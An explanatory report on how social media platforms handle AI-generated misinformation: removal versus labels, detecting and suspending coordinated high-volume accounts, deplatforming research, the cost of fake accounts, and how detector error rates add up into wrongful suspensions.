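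Both counts cover only the decisions that platforms reported, not all the AI-made posts they found. Suppose a platform labelled a million AI posts, deleted ten thousand, and reported only the deletions. The database would show a removal rate of 100%, although the platform had deleted only about 1% of the posts it acted on. The "synthetic media" tag also doesn't show why a post was removed.

In the same team's feed audit, however, most of the deepfakes on risky subjects were still online without an AI label.

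### When removal does more than a label

The main argument for removal is that a label leaves much of a video's influence in place. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a fake confession kept about 37% of its effect despite a specific warning. Removal prevents any effect on later viewers but does not help people who have already watched.

Given that 37%, deleting a video prevents more false belief than warning every viewer from the start only if the deletion happens before about 37% of the views. An ordinary "AI-generated" label is much weaker than the warning in the experiment, so a later deletion could still prevent more false belief than such a label. If the platform can delete or warn at the same moment, deletion always prevents more.

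Removal that needs human judgement is often slow. The councillor video had been online for about ten months when the Board ordered Meta to delete it. The album and video had only about 5,000 views, almost all of them probably from the first days.

Some posts also do harm even if nobody believes them. Viewers who know that a sexualised image is fake can still use it to humiliate the woman it shows, and an AI label would do little for her. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of the campaigner eating junk food. The argument for removing such posts is much stronger than for removing the bridge video, which does harm almost entirely because people think it is real.

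### What removal can destroy

Political satire often attributes invented words to politicians, so a platform that deleted every false portrayal would delete a lot of satire. But people who want to deceive can also easily claim that their posts are satire. Meta argued that the councillor video was satirical because it reversed her known position, yet viewers who didn't know her position couldn't have recognised the joke. A label is a reasonable compromise because it does little harm to a real joke and makes a fake less credible.

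A fake video can also depict a real event. During the 2025 war, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. Forensic analysts later judged that the video was probably AI-generated, but the attack was real. Deleting the video would have removed false evidence of a real event, but also a record of what a government minister had published. A correction underneath could have explained that the video was probably fake and that the attack had happened.

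Wrongly removing a post also does more harm than wrongly labelling it, because removal hides genuine footage that people could otherwise judge for themselves, perhaps during the few hours when it matters. An appeal can restore the post, but it can't recover the audience lost while the post was down. The Board noted that during the crises in Venezuela and Iran, people had claimed that authentic content was fabricated. If a platform removed suspected deepfakes readily, anyone embarrassed by a real video would have a reason to report it as a deepfake.

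### How users respond, and where copies go

There is very little evidence on how users respond when a platform removes an AI-made post. The label experiments compared labelled posts with unlabelled ones, not deleted ones, and the EU database records platforms' decisions but not how users reacted. People who saw a post before its removal may never learn that it was false, because any note or sceptical comment disappears with it. Some may take the removal as a sign that the post was true. It is also unclear whether removal makes the person who posted it more careful. Displayed Community Notes did not detectably reduce later misleading posts, and no study has shown that removal does better with AI-made ones.

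Removing one post has limited effect if copies remain online. The Haifa video closely resembled one from TikTok that the news agency AFP had already identified as fake, but Meta applies a fact-checker's rating only to identical and nearly identical posts, which may be why it missed this one. A deepfake that Facebook deletes can stay up on X, and its maker can generate a new version in minutes.

The Haifa post eventually came down because of how the page's administrators had behaved, not because it was false. The Board noticed signs of deception around the page and asked Meta who ran it. Meta found that the administrators had broken its rules on inauthentic behaviour and engagement abuse, and disabled three accounts, which also removed the page and the video. The page had 161,000 followers and had been eligible to earn money from them. Six users had reported the video nine times without result.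 The Board concluded that enforcing the rules on account behaviour earlier could have prevented the harm more reliably than dealing with posts one by one.

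## Finding and suspending high-volume accounts

High-volume posters are accounts, or groups of linked accounts, that publish far more than an ordinary user, often automatically. Platforms often act against them based on their behaviour, as Meta did with the Haifa page. Someone who posts ten generated videos a day on each of 40 accounts produces 400 videos a day. A platform that reviews posts one at a time has to make 400 decisions, but a single decision to suspend the accounts would stop all of the videos.

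Cheap AI generation has also weakened an older defence, in which a platform stores a fingerprint of a deleted video and blocks later copies. An AI tool can make a slightly different version for every account, with a new voice or in another language, so no two files match. The operator will find it harder to vary other details, such as the phone she uses, when she posts and who receives the earnings.

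### Who the high-volume posters are

*Agentic AI Accounts* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), the AI Forensics study of automated TikTok accounts whose labelling rates appear above, examined such accounts in detail. The researchers used a new TikTok profile to show interest in AI videos, noted which accounts TikTok recommended, and followed 354 of them from 13 August to 13 September 2025. These accounts had 4.5 billion views and 43,798 posts, including 9,898 posted during that month. The study's summary mistakenly dates all 43,798 posts to that month. About two-thirds of the accounts were created in 2025, and a similar share kept to one theme.

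Most of the accounts did not post often enough to stand out, and only 61 of the 205 that added posts during the month averaged more than one a day. The busiest, which published synthetic "citizen journalism", uploaded 374 videos, and 99 of them passed 10,000 views. None of the ten most active accounts was among the ten most viewed, because a few hits can draw more views than hundreds of failures. Posting in bulk gives an operator more chances of a hit, and the operator can spread the posts over several accounts.

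The account realscarytok, which passed off invented stories as footage of real events, had gathered more than 85 million views on 1,333 videos by mid-September 2025. It became inaccessible a month later, but its operator had two other accounts.

Facebook had a similar problem when AI tools mostly made still images. In *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) studied 125 Facebook Pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. The median Page had 81,000 followers. Many posted pictures of log cabins, children or Jesus, with captions such as "Made it with my own hands". Spam Pages put a link to a website full of ads in the first comment, while scam Pages tried to sell products that didn't exist or collect personal details.

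Some of the Pages were stolen. One of them, "Life Nature", had belonged to a touring band and had about 9,400 followers until December 2023, when it changed its name and began posting AI images. It gained some 300,000 followers within about a week, far more than the new posts could plausibly have attracted. Fifty of the 125 Pages had changed their names.

### Money-driven and state-backed operators

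Most high-volume posters seem to want money. Michigan Public (2025) interviewed a YouTube creator who makes each of his AI videos in an hour or two. In his best month he earned $9,000, more than a year's pay in the entry-level jobs he expected to find after graduating. Other creators publish much faster, hoping to earn similar amounts.

Few operators of these automated accounts probably make money. TikTok's main payment programme requires 10,000 followers, 100,000 views in the past 30 days and videos at least a minute long, and Stanusch and colleagues found that only 13% of the accounts' posts qualified. Most AI clips last five to eight seconds, so some operators reached a minute by stitching together several versions of the same scene. Others advertised health supplements or sold courses on making viral AI videos. The cost of trying is low, though, as the researchers estimate that each operator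 had spent between $1 and $1,237 on generating videos.

State-backed operators want to influence opinion, so they can run at a loss for years. In March 2026, British MPs questioned executives from Meta, TikTok and X about these operators. The Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records that Meta had taken down more than 250 deceptive networks from over 70 countries, about half of which targeted people abroad. More than 40 came from Russia and more than 30 from Iran. TikTok had disrupted 38 covert influence networks in six months. Neither company said how many of its networks used generative AI.

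Accounts in these networks may also lie dormant or post harmless material for months, then switch to posting about a war or an election. Meta saw this after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when dormant accounts changed subject within about a week. A rule based on posting rate would miss such an account until it became active.

TikTok calls a network a covert influence operation only if its accounts work together, mislead users or TikTok's systems about their identity, location or purpose, and try to manipulate public debate. A network that sells supplements doesn't meet the last condition, so TikTok has to deal with it under its ordinary spam rules. Meta also looks for networks that mislead people, and considers whether they use false identities. Neither definition requires the posts to be false, and TikTok's representative told MPs that individual posts in such a network may not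 break any content rule.

### Signals that link accounts

Platforms keep their exact methods secret to make evasion harder, but the main kinds of evidence are well known. Each kind can also have an innocent explanation.

| Signal | Suspicious example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Posting rate | One account uploads 70 videos in a day | A sports channel posts every clip from a tournament |
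| Near-duplicate content | Dozens of accounts use one script with small changes | People are copying a popular meme |
| Shared device or connection | Forty accounts log in from one phone | A family or office shares a connection |
| Shared links or payment details | Unrelated pages send readers to one website or collect earnings in one bank account | A publisher owns several brands |
| Synchronised timing | Accounts upload within the same few seconds, day after day | A company uses scheduling software |
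| Sudden change | A band's page becomes a nature page and gains 300,000 followers | A business has rebranded |

Accounts can also reveal that they are fake when they stop posting. The committee's chair asked X about 1,300 accounts that had posed as Scottish nationalists, drawn 224 million views and stopped posting when Iran's internet shut down. X's representative, Wifredo Fernández, said the company had acted against some of them and had found them through both its own detection and outside reports.

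A platform can group accounts by linking any two that share something unusual. Suppose accounts A and B log in from the same phone, B and C send viewers to the same shop, and C and D publish near-identical scripts. A and D have nothing in common, but they end up in the same group through B and C. The platform can then judge the group as a whole, including members that have barely posted.

One weak signal isn't enough to link two accounts on a large platform, because too many pairs will match by chance. A million accounts make about 500 billion pairs, so if two genuine accounts match on a signal once in 10,000 times, the platform will make about 50 million false links. Requiring a second signal that is just as rare cuts this to about 5,000, and a third cuts it to fewer than one. This assumes that the signals are independent, which they often aren't. Two shops that use the same scheduling software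 may upload at the same moment, use the same video template and connect through the same servers.

Meta and TikTok try to map a whole network before they remove any of it, because removing one account early would warn the people running the others. TikTok's representative compared this to a dawn police raid, in which officers go through every door at once. Meta said that the mapping usually takes hours or days, and weeks at most. The network can keep posting during that time. Operators may also coordinate in encrypted chats, so the platform can see only the resulting posts.

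### Google's cluster system

The most detailed public description of grouping comes from Google. Mathur, Liu and colleagues, in *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, describe a "Scalable Cluster Termination System" for video platforms. A cluster is a group of channels that one person or program probably controls. The system works in five steps:

1. **Group the channels.** One classifier looks for common control in Google's private data. It examines how channels use Google's programming interfaces, when events happen on them, and what metadata AI tools have left behind.
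2. **Compare the content.** A second classifier checks whether the grouped channels contain similar AI-made material. A cluster becomes a suspect only if both classifiers flag it.
3. **Summarise each channel.** A model takes in video frames, sound, transcripts, titles and descriptions, along with how quickly the channel uploads and how soon it published its first video. It turns all this into a short text.
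4. **Judge the channel.** A language model (the paper's example is Gemini 2.0 Flash) reads the text and scores the channel.
5. **Decide.** A very high score triggers automatic enforcement, and clearly acceptable channels leave the process. Human reviewers handle the rest.

The system looks for repeated storylines and inhuman upload speeds rather than visual flaws such as a hand with six fingers. A better video generator would not remove these patterns. When a new generator appears, Google can adapt the language model by retraining a small add-on instead of the entire model. According to the paper, however, there is little test data on recent generators such as Sora and Kling.

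Google reports the content classifier's performance on three kinds of material. Recall is the share of all relevant cases that the model found.

| Material | Automatic decision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories read by an AI voice | Violation | 95% | 83% |
| Stories read by an AI voice | Approval | 93% | 95% |
| Sexual content | Violation | 95% | 68% |
| Sexual content | Approval | 88% | 95% |
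| Shocking or gory content that could harm children | Approval | 72% | 95% |

Google set the threshold for punishment high, so that only about one in 20 automatic violations is wrong. As a result, the model misses nearly a third of the violating sexual content. The last row is more worrying, because 28% of the gory material that the model approved should have been rejected. The paper labels these figures as training results, so they may overstate the system's accuracy. None of the three categories covers misinformation.

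In an abstract, Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) report that the system shut down 50,000 clusters containing 130,000 channels in six months on "a major Online Video Platform". This is the best-known result, but it isn't in the full paper of the same title. Many reports assumed the platform was YouTube, but Google had not confirmed this, according to Outlook Respawn's *Google AI Spam System Terminated 130K Channels in Six Months* (2026).

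Those totals give an average of 2.6 channels per cluster. If every cluster had at least two channels, most must have had two or three, far fewer than the hundreds of accounts usually associated with a botnet. Some clusters may be remnants of larger networks after earlier removals. Others could belong to one person with a main channel and a spare.

Google later rewrote the abstract. The new version, by Liu, Tan and Liu (2026), drops the 130,000 figure.

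| | First abstract | Later abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Deployed on a platform | Designed for platforms |
| What it does with clusters | Identifies and terminates them | Identifies and triages them |
| Main result | 130,000 channels ended in six months | False positive rate below 0.05% on 16,250 candidate channels a week |
| Review time saved | About 83 hours, over an unstated period | More than 1,100 hours a week |

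"Triage" suggests that the system sorts cases for someone else to decide, which is a much weaker claim than termination. Google hasn't explained the change, so it is unclear whether the first abstract overstated what a live system did or the second understates it.

The accuracy claims are also hard to compare. Terminating 130,000 channels in six months means about 5,000 a week, of which about 250 would be mistakes at 95% precision. But according to the full paper's conclusion, fewer than 1% of decisions were overturned, which would be under 50 a week if that figure covers all terminated channels. A false positive rate below 0.05% on 16,250 candidates would mean at most eight false positives.

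These figures could all be correct because they measure different things. The 95% figure applies only to the content classifier, and also requiring a suspicious cluster should prevent many of its mistakes. The overturn rate leaves out channel owners who never appealed or whose justified appeals failed. The later abstract doesn't explain how the researchers decided which candidates were genuine.

Google has also described a tool for cases where the evidence of coordination has gaps. In *The Synthetic Gap* (Mathur, Zhao and colleagues), three AI agents examine channels' behaviour, content and links to each other, and a fourth weighs the findings. In one sample finding, every channel in a cluster has the same operating system version and uploads within the same five seconds. The researchers plan to measure accuracy, among other things, but publish no results.

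### Rules against volume

YouTube's *Spam Policy* has a section on "Automated or synthetic mass-production" that bans using AI or other automated tools to "churn out high volumes of similar content with minimal changes". Its example is a set of channels that reuse the same background music and repetitive AI images in videos narrated from AI-written scripts. The policy allows trying out a new tool or posting a few versions of a video.

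The rule would apply even if every script were accurate. A hundred near-identical videos that correctly explain how to boil an egg could break it. The woman who made one persuasive video of a bridge collapse would fall under it only if she went on to post dozens more from the same template.

X's rules also mostly concern how an account behaves. Its Authenticity policy covers fake identities, coordinated accounts, bulk posting and unauthorised automation. However, the part on manipulated or out-of-context media depends on whether the content could mislead people.

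In July 2026, TikTok announced that it was testing better ways to detect accounts devoted to AI-generated spam about politics and current events, financial advice or medicine, according to Search Engine Journal's *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*. TikTok chose these subjects because misleading content about them could do more harm. It hasn't explained how it will define such accounts or what it will do about them, and an account could presumably qualify without posting anything false.

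Platforms have practical reasons to prefer rules about behaviour. Software can count uploads and compare devices whatever language the posts are in, but checking a medical claim takes expertise and time. A company that closes an account for spam also avoids ruling on a political dispute. But these systems have almost nothing to detect when someone posts one damaging falsehood a month, by hand and from a single account.

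### Measures short of suspension

A platform can respond in stages when it is unsure about an account or the offence is minor. The table lists example responses from mildest to most severe.

| Measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Challenge | X makes a suspected spam account pass an anti-spam check |
| Account label | Instagram has a label for profiles built around an AI-generated person |
| Limits on posting | X restricts programs from replying automatically to people who haven't mentioned them, and can temporarily withdraw features |
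| Less distribution | Facebook shows a spam account's posts to fewer people and ranks its comments lower |
| Loss of revenue | X stops paying an account for 90 days if it posts unlabelled AI videos of armed conflict |
| Strikes | YouTube can end a channel that receives three strikes within 90 days |
| Suspension or termination | The owner loses the account |

Under its spam policy, YouTube may stop a channel's earnings or terminate the channel without first applying lesser penalties.

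In a letter to Parliament, *Follow-ups from March Committee hearing*, Wifredo Fernandez (2026) says that X sets its precision targets according to how serious the violation is and how easily it can reverse the penalty. This is a sensible way to choose between measures. A platform might reasonably ask an account to pass a check when it is 60% sure the account is spam, since a genuine user loses only a minute, but permanent suspension calls for much stronger evidence.

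The right measure also depends on the motive. X introduced its 90-day rule in March 2026, after users had posted fake battle scenes from the war with Iran to earn money from views, according to Danielle de Wolfe's report for LBC, *X suspends 800 million accounts in one year over manipulation attempts*. Losing three months' income could deter those users, but not a state-backed network. Even a money-driven account can keep earning from a fake battle if it adds the label. Meta removes state-backed networks entirely. It also publishes its findings and shares evidence with law enforcement and other platforms, hoping to make the operation harder to rebuild.

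YouTube had taken a similar step in July 2025, when it stopped paying for mass-produced or repetitive videos, while stressing that channels that use AI to improve their storytelling could still earn money. Meta's December 2026 penalty for undisclosed AI use is a related measure that can cut off recommendations for a whole account.

### What the announced totals count

Companies like to announce how many accounts they have closed. These totals are often enormous, but they measure different things.

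| Announcement | What it counts | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| X, 2024: 799 million | Permanent suspensions for spam and platform manipulation | How many accounts had ever posted |
| Meta, first half of 2025: about 10 million | Facebook profiles removed for impersonating large content producers | How many used AI |
| Meta, first half of 2025: about 500,000 | Accounts penalised for spam and inauthentic behaviour, with measures such as reduced distribution | How many Meta later removed |
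| TikTok, first quarter of 2026: over 86 million | Fake accounts removed | How many posted AI content |
| X, July 2026: 42,000 | Accounts removed for automating replies with chatbots | How many people ran them |

X's figure of 799 million suspended accounts puzzled the MPs, because X has only about 600 million active users. Fernández said that X doesn't count the suspended accounts as users and often stops them before they post anything. The figure therefore mostly reflects how often spammers try to open accounts. If one program tries to open a thousand accounts and X blocks them all, the total rises by a thousand, even though nobody has seen any posts from them.

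In a letter six weeks later, X reported 465.9 million suspensions for "Platform Manipulation and Spam" in the year to September 2024, and 282.6 million for "Multiple Accounts and Coordination" in the following year. Together they come to 748.5 million over two years, less than the 799 million that X had given for 2024 alone. The second category is probably narrower than the first, so the missing suspensions may be under other headings. The apparent fall between the two years could therefore be a change in how X categorized suspensions, and it doesn't show that spam fell.

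*Meta removes 10 million Facebook profiles in effort to combat spam* (Vallese, 2025) reports that Meta removed 10 million profiles that were deceptive about who ran them, whatever they posted. These would include an impostor who copied a cookery channel's genuine recipes, but not a creator who invented medical advice under her own name. The article also reports that 500,000 accounts received milder penalties, meant to make it harder for them to earn money from their posts. The two figures count different penalties, though people sometimes add them together.

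X's total of 42,000 is much smaller, but these accounts were active and, by definition, used AI. *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts and narrates the sweep live* (Antonio Fernandez, 2026) reports that X's head of product, Nikita Bier, posted updates for about 24 hours as the company removed them. Bier objected that software was replying to people without a human in the loop. He said that most of the accounts were posting "thought-leadership slop" about AI to attract followers and then paid promotion from AI companies, and that 99.99% of spam on X has an economic motive. X has published no data to support that percentage, and it is most likely to miss covert political accounts.

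Some spammers used X's own Grok to write their replies. One operator changed methods 40 times in six months.

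## What account suspensions achieve

A platform can suspend millions of accounts without reducing the misinformation its users see. The effect depends largely on whether a few accounts produce most of the misinformation and how easily their owners can return. The best evidence comes from Twitter in 2020 and 2021, before AI tools made mass posting cheap.

### A few people and most of the fake news

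In *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024) studied 664,391 registered American voters who used Twitter around the 2020 presidential election. In this group, 2,107 people (0.3%) posted 80% of the links to fake news sites.

"Fake news" here means stories from sites that look like news outlets but lack their editorial standards, so a true story from such a site still counts. When the researchers checked 50 of these posts, they traced the main claim in 17 to a falsehood that fact-checkers had already identified. Some of the others may also have been false, but the 80% is a share of links to such sites, not of proven falsehoods.

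About 5.2% of the voters followed at least one of these "supersharers", who supplied nearly a quarter of the fake news available to their average follower.

They were also mostly real people, with an average age of 58, and 59% of them were women. The researchers estimated that at most 7.1% were bots. Supersharers posted at ordinary times of day, and three-quarters of their tweets were retweets, apparently made by hand. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues suggest that this is why many escaped Twitter's purges of inauthentic accounts. Checks for shared devices and synchronised uploads won't catch a person who retweets by hand all day.

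The 80% figure also relies on hindsight, whereas a platform has to choose whom to suspend in advance. The researchers therefore identified the 1,639 heaviest sharers in August 2020 and calculated that suspending them would have removed about 67% of the fake news links that the whole group shared from September to November, provided that none of the 1,639 opened a new account. Twitter eventually suspended 23% of the supersharers, but 85% of those suspensions came in January 2021, two months after the election.

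### The suspensions of January 2021

In the days after a crowd attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter suspended about 70,000 accounts for spreading misinformation, along with President Donald Trump's account. McCabe and colleagues (2024), in *Nature*, treated the suspensions as a natural experiment, a real event that lets researchers compare behaviour before and after without arranging anything themselves.

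Researchers tracked how often more than half a million American Twitter users linked to known misinformation sites between June 2020 and February 2021. They had matched these users to voter records, which kept out most bots. The panel included 1,361 of the users suspended after the January 6 riots, according to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*. Those users had shared nearly a quarter of the misinformation in the group studied, according to Research Career's *De-platform effect checked*.

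Misinformation on Twitter fell sharply after the suspensions, partly because the suspended users could no longer post. Users who had followed them and stayed on Twitter also posted less misinformation, most likely because they had less of it to share.

Some users who were not suspended left on their own. According to *Study shows banning false information traffickers online can improve public discourse* (2024), a release from the University of California, Riverside, more than half of the roughly 600 people in the panel who had shared the most misinformation were gone after the suspensions. The number of people in the panel sharing material from QAnon, a pro-Trump conspiracy movement, fell from about 650 to 200 within two weeks.

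It is much harder to say how much of this the suspensions caused. The riot may have embarrassed people into silence. Congress had just confirmed the election result and Trump left office two weeks later, so claims of a stolen election were losing their purpose. Miller and Hendrix (2024) report in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* that, for these reasons, the researchers could not reliably estimate the size of the effect. They add that misinformation had stayed high from the November election until 6 January, whereas in 2016 it fell as soon as the election was over. This makes a gradual loss of interest a less likely explanation, but the riot and the suspensions were only days apart, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

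Twitter also found only some of the people spreading misinformation, as *How online misinformation works* (2025) points out, so a more thorough sweep might have achieved more.

### Others take up the subject

The evidence over a longer period is less encouraging. Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed more than 400 million tweets about COVID vaccines from February 2020 to December 2022. They grouped accounts into communities by who retweeted whom, and compared each community's activity with the level expected from its earlier trend.

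The community around Trump's account produced a much smaller share of the vaccine tweets after January 2021. Two neighbouring communities, of right-wing influencers and commentators, produced a much larger share from March 2021 onwards. The odds that a given tweet came from the influencers were about 3.6 times higher than predicted, and for the commentators they were about 2.7 times higher. People also retweeted both communities more, relative to their follower numbers, and both linked to less reliable sites than before.

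This is compatible with the findings of McCabe and colleagues, who counted links on every subject over a few weeks. Broniatowski and colleagues followed one subject for nearly two years, during which governments rolled out vaccines and some employers required them. Those events would have given right-wing commentators plenty to say even without the suspensions. The researchers describe an association and don't claim that the suspensions caused the increase. Still, other accounts had clearly taken the place of the suspended ones.

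Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, controlled for outside events by matching Twitter users to Reddit accounts that had shared similar news. Reddit users saw the same riot on television but did not experience the mass suspension. The news links shared by the Twitter users became more politically extreme straight away, returned to their earlier level within a few weeks and then kept moving towards the centre. The Reddit accounts showed neither the initial increase nor the later move towards the centre. The study measured political lean, not accuracy, so it provides little direct evidence about misinformation, but it suggests that the backlash among remaining users was short.

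### Moving to other sites

A suspended user can move to a more permissive platform. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, studied an extreme case, the shutdown of a whole network. Parler, which was popular with the American far right, went offline on 11 January 2021 when Amazon stopped hosting it, and returned on 25 February. While it was offline, the chance that a Parler user visited another fringe site on a given day rose by 10.9 percentage points on computers and 15.9 on phones. Their total activity on fringe sites did not fall significantly.

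Those people had already chosen a fringe site, so they lost little by moving to another, whereas people who leave Twitter lose far more. Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli's *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (2023) covers 454 prominent users who moved to Gettr, a similar site, after Twitter banned them. On an average day, 53% of them were active on Gettr, compared with 10% of 1,588 prominent users who still had Twitter accounts.

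The banned users were keen, but they had a very small audience on Gettr. About 785,000 accounts had ever posted there, and only 4% of its ordinary users were active on a given day, or about 31,000 people. Reddit's bans had a similar result. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* reports that members of two banned communities generally posted less after moving to the site Voat than they had on Reddit.

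Suspension therefore seems to shrink the audience for misinformation more reliably than it stops people from spreading it. That is worthwhile for a platform, though it may leave a small, committed group with nobody to contradict them.

### From people to generated accounts

Suspension does less harm to someone who runs forty accounts of generated videos than to a supersharer, who loses followers gained over years. The operator keeps the other thirty-nine accounts and all the files. TikTok and similar apps also recommend videos from accounts that viewers don't follow, so a new account can find an audience without winning back the old followers.

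The direct effect should still apply, because a suspended account can't post. The effect on followers may be weaker, since AI-made posts mostly collect likes and depend less on loyal followers sharing them. Migration also matters less, because a spammer who wants advertising money has a strong incentive to return to the same platform rather than move to Gettr.

Nobody has measured whether AI-made misinformation is concentrated in as few accounts as the fake news links of 2020 were. On X, accounts that posted it had fewer flagged posts each than other misleading accounts, which suggests it may be less concentrated. If so, suspending a small number of accounts would remove a smaller share of it than of the 2020 links.

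### Buying fake accounts

Researchers can buy fake engagement to test how easily an operator can replace a lost account. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) did this in autumn 2025 for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga, and reported the results in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*. They put 126 non-political posts on seven platforms and paid ten sellers for fake likes, comments, shares, views and followers. They identified 30,011 fake accounts that delivered these, and checked five weeks later which still existed.

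| Platform | Fake accounts removed | Fake accounts still active | Bought engagement still showing after four weeks | Price of one fake account (euro cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte (Russia) | 96% | 4% | 70% | 71.5 |
| X | 82% | 18% | 43% | 1.3 |
| YouTube | 55% | 45% | 56% | 6.7 |
| Bluesky | 55% | 45% | 100% | 11.6 |
| Facebook | 39% | 61% | 79% | 8.6 |
| Instagram | 22% | 78% | 84% | 0.8 |
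| TikTok | 4% | 96% | 68% or 83% | 7.2 |

(The report gives both figures for TikTok's remaining engagement, one in a table and one in the text.)

The average removal rate across the seven platforms rose from 13% in 2024 to 50.4%, a large improvement in enforcement. But suspending an account often leaves the engagement it produced in place, so a video that bots made popular can stay popular after they are removed. Bluesky removed more than half of the fake accounts but none of the engagement they had sold, and VKontakte removed nearly all of the accounts but kept 70% of the engagement.

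Five days after the researchers filed user reports on a sample of the fake accounts, no platform had removed more than a quarter of them. X had removed 2.5%, but its own systems had probably already caught the accounts that were easiest to recognise.

Account prices give some indication of how hard it is to open an account, but not a consistent one. Facebook and Bluesky suspended automatically created accounts immediately. TikTok and YouTube let the researchers' program register without a CAPTCHA, the puzzle meant to keep software out. X and Instagram required one, but a paid service can solve it, and their accounts were the cheapest.

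Most of these accounts existed to amplify other people's posts, and their sellers probably expected to lose them. The 28 accounts that the researchers opened to publish the posts are more like an AI video channel. After two months, Bluesky had removed all four of the researchers' accounts on its platform, and X had removed two of four. The researchers also built a program that wrote posts, made images and videos with AI, and published them on all the platforms with nobody involved after set-up. They found that €10 would pay for hundreds of videos.

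### What a replacement costs

We can use these prices to estimate how much a suspension costs an operator. Suppose each of an operator's accounts posts one generated video a day, and each video costs 4 cents to make and gets 500 views. The operator's cost per thousand views is the price of an account plus the cost of its videos, divided by the thousands of views it gets before the platform suspends the account.

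The first column of costs below assumes that an account costs 10 cents, in line with the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. It puts the average cost of verifying a new account by text message at about 10 US cents on X and Instagram and 11 on TikTok. The next column assumes €5, a little above the average in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID. The last column also assumes 10 cents, but with a new account getting no views for its first ten days while the platform works out whom to show it to.

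| Account survives | 10-cent account | €5 account | 10-cent account, ten days without views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 days | €0.085 | €0.33 | €0.11 |
| 20 days | €0.09 | €0.58 | €0.18 |
| 10 days | €0.10 | €1.08 | No views at all |

If accounts cost 10 cents and find viewers immediately, removing them twice as fast raises the operator's costs by only 6%, because nearly all the money goes on videos the operator would have made anyway. With €5 accounts, removing them twice as fast raises costs by 76%. An operator who earns 50 cents per thousand views would make a profit if accounts lasted 40 days and a loss if they lasted 20.

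The last column shows another way to make fast detection more effective. The accounts cost the same as before, but the operator gains nothing if the platform finds them within ten days. Platforms partly control the length of this period, because they decide how soon to recommend a newcomer's posts. A long delay would also hold back every genuine newcomer.

The total number of suspensions doesn't measure any of this. An operator who keeps 100 accounts running needs about 910 replacements a year if each lasts 40 days, and about 1,825 if each lasts 20. The platform could therefore double its suspensions while the operator still had 100 accounts online and viewers saw as many fakes as before. If accounts became so expensive that the operator gave up, the total would fall, which would make the platform's enforcement look weaker.

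This reasoning assumes that the operator wants to make a profit, but higher costs also mean that a state-backed network gets fewer accounts for the same budget. Governments can raise these costs too. The Cambridge researchers think restricting the supply of SIM cards would limit fake accounts, because each one starts with a phone number. In April 2025 the United Kingdom became the first European country to outlaw SIM farms, the banks of cards that sellers use to pass the text-message check.

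Outsiders would need to know how long suspended accounts had been open and how many views they had collected to judge a platform's suspensions. X says it often stops spam accounts before they post, which is the most encouraging thing it has said about its 799 million suspensions, but it has not said how often this happens.

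## Genuine authors penalised by mistake

Suspending accounts sooner limits what spammers can publish, but it gives a platform less evidence about each account, so the platform is likely to suspend more genuine users. Labels, limits on reach and removals can also penalise genuine users by mistake. Even accurate software can wrongly flag many posts, because most of the posts it checks are innocent.

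### Why an accurate detector can be mostly wrong

Suppose a detector catches 90% of the AI-made posts that break a platform's rules and wrongly flags only 1% of all other posts. If 5,000 of one million posts (0.5%) are AI-made and break the rules, the detector correctly flags 4,500 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 995,000, which is 9,950 posts. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is therefore 31%.

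If targets made up 5% of the posts, the same detector would flag 45,000 posts correctly and 9,500 wrongly, a precision of 83%. The table gives the precision of four detectors that all catch 90% of targets.

| Innocent posts wrongly flagged | Precision if 0.5% of posts are targets | Precision if 5% are targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82% | 98% |
| 1% | 31% | 83% |
| 5% | 8% | 49% |
| 15% | 3% | 24% |

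A detector's precision can therefore be much lower in a real feed than in a laboratory test. GPT-5-mini's precision was 79% in the test by Chrysidis and colleagues, where half of the images were AI-generated. In a feed where only 5% are, its precision would be about 16%.

A platform can raise the precision of its existing detector by running it only where the posts it is meant to catch are common, such as among posts that several users have reported. This works less well if people report genuine posts to silence their authors.

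### When flags add up on one account

Platforms often punish repeated violations, so even a detector with a low error rate can cause wrongful suspensions. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-made posts and its errors are independent, someone who makes 200 such posts has an 87% chance of at least one false flag and about a 32% chance of three or more. YouTube can end a channel after three strikes in 90 days. If every flag became a strike, a local news channel that posted 200 genuine videos in that time would have about a 32% chance of losing its account.

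| Genuine posts | At least one false flag | Three or more false flags | At least 10% of posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 200 | 87% | 32% | Almost 0 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 99.7% | Almost 0 |

Judging accounts by the number of posts flagged penalises people for posting a lot. Using the share of posts flagged avoids this but is harsher on small accounts, because two mistaken flags in 20 posts already make 10%. Spammers could also lower their share by adding harmless posts. It makes sense to require both a minimum number and a minimum share. Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires platforms to consider both the number of clearly illegal posts and their proportion of the user's posts before suspending someone for frequently posting such content.

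Errors are not fully independent, however. A detector reacts to features of a post, and one person's posts have many features in common. If a photographer's camera smooths skin in a way that resembles AI output, the detector may flag every portrait she takes. In the extreme case, all the false flags would fall on the same 1% of people, and the detector would flag everything they posted. Three flags would then be no better evidence against them than one, and a rule based on the share of a person's posts that are flagged would not protect them.

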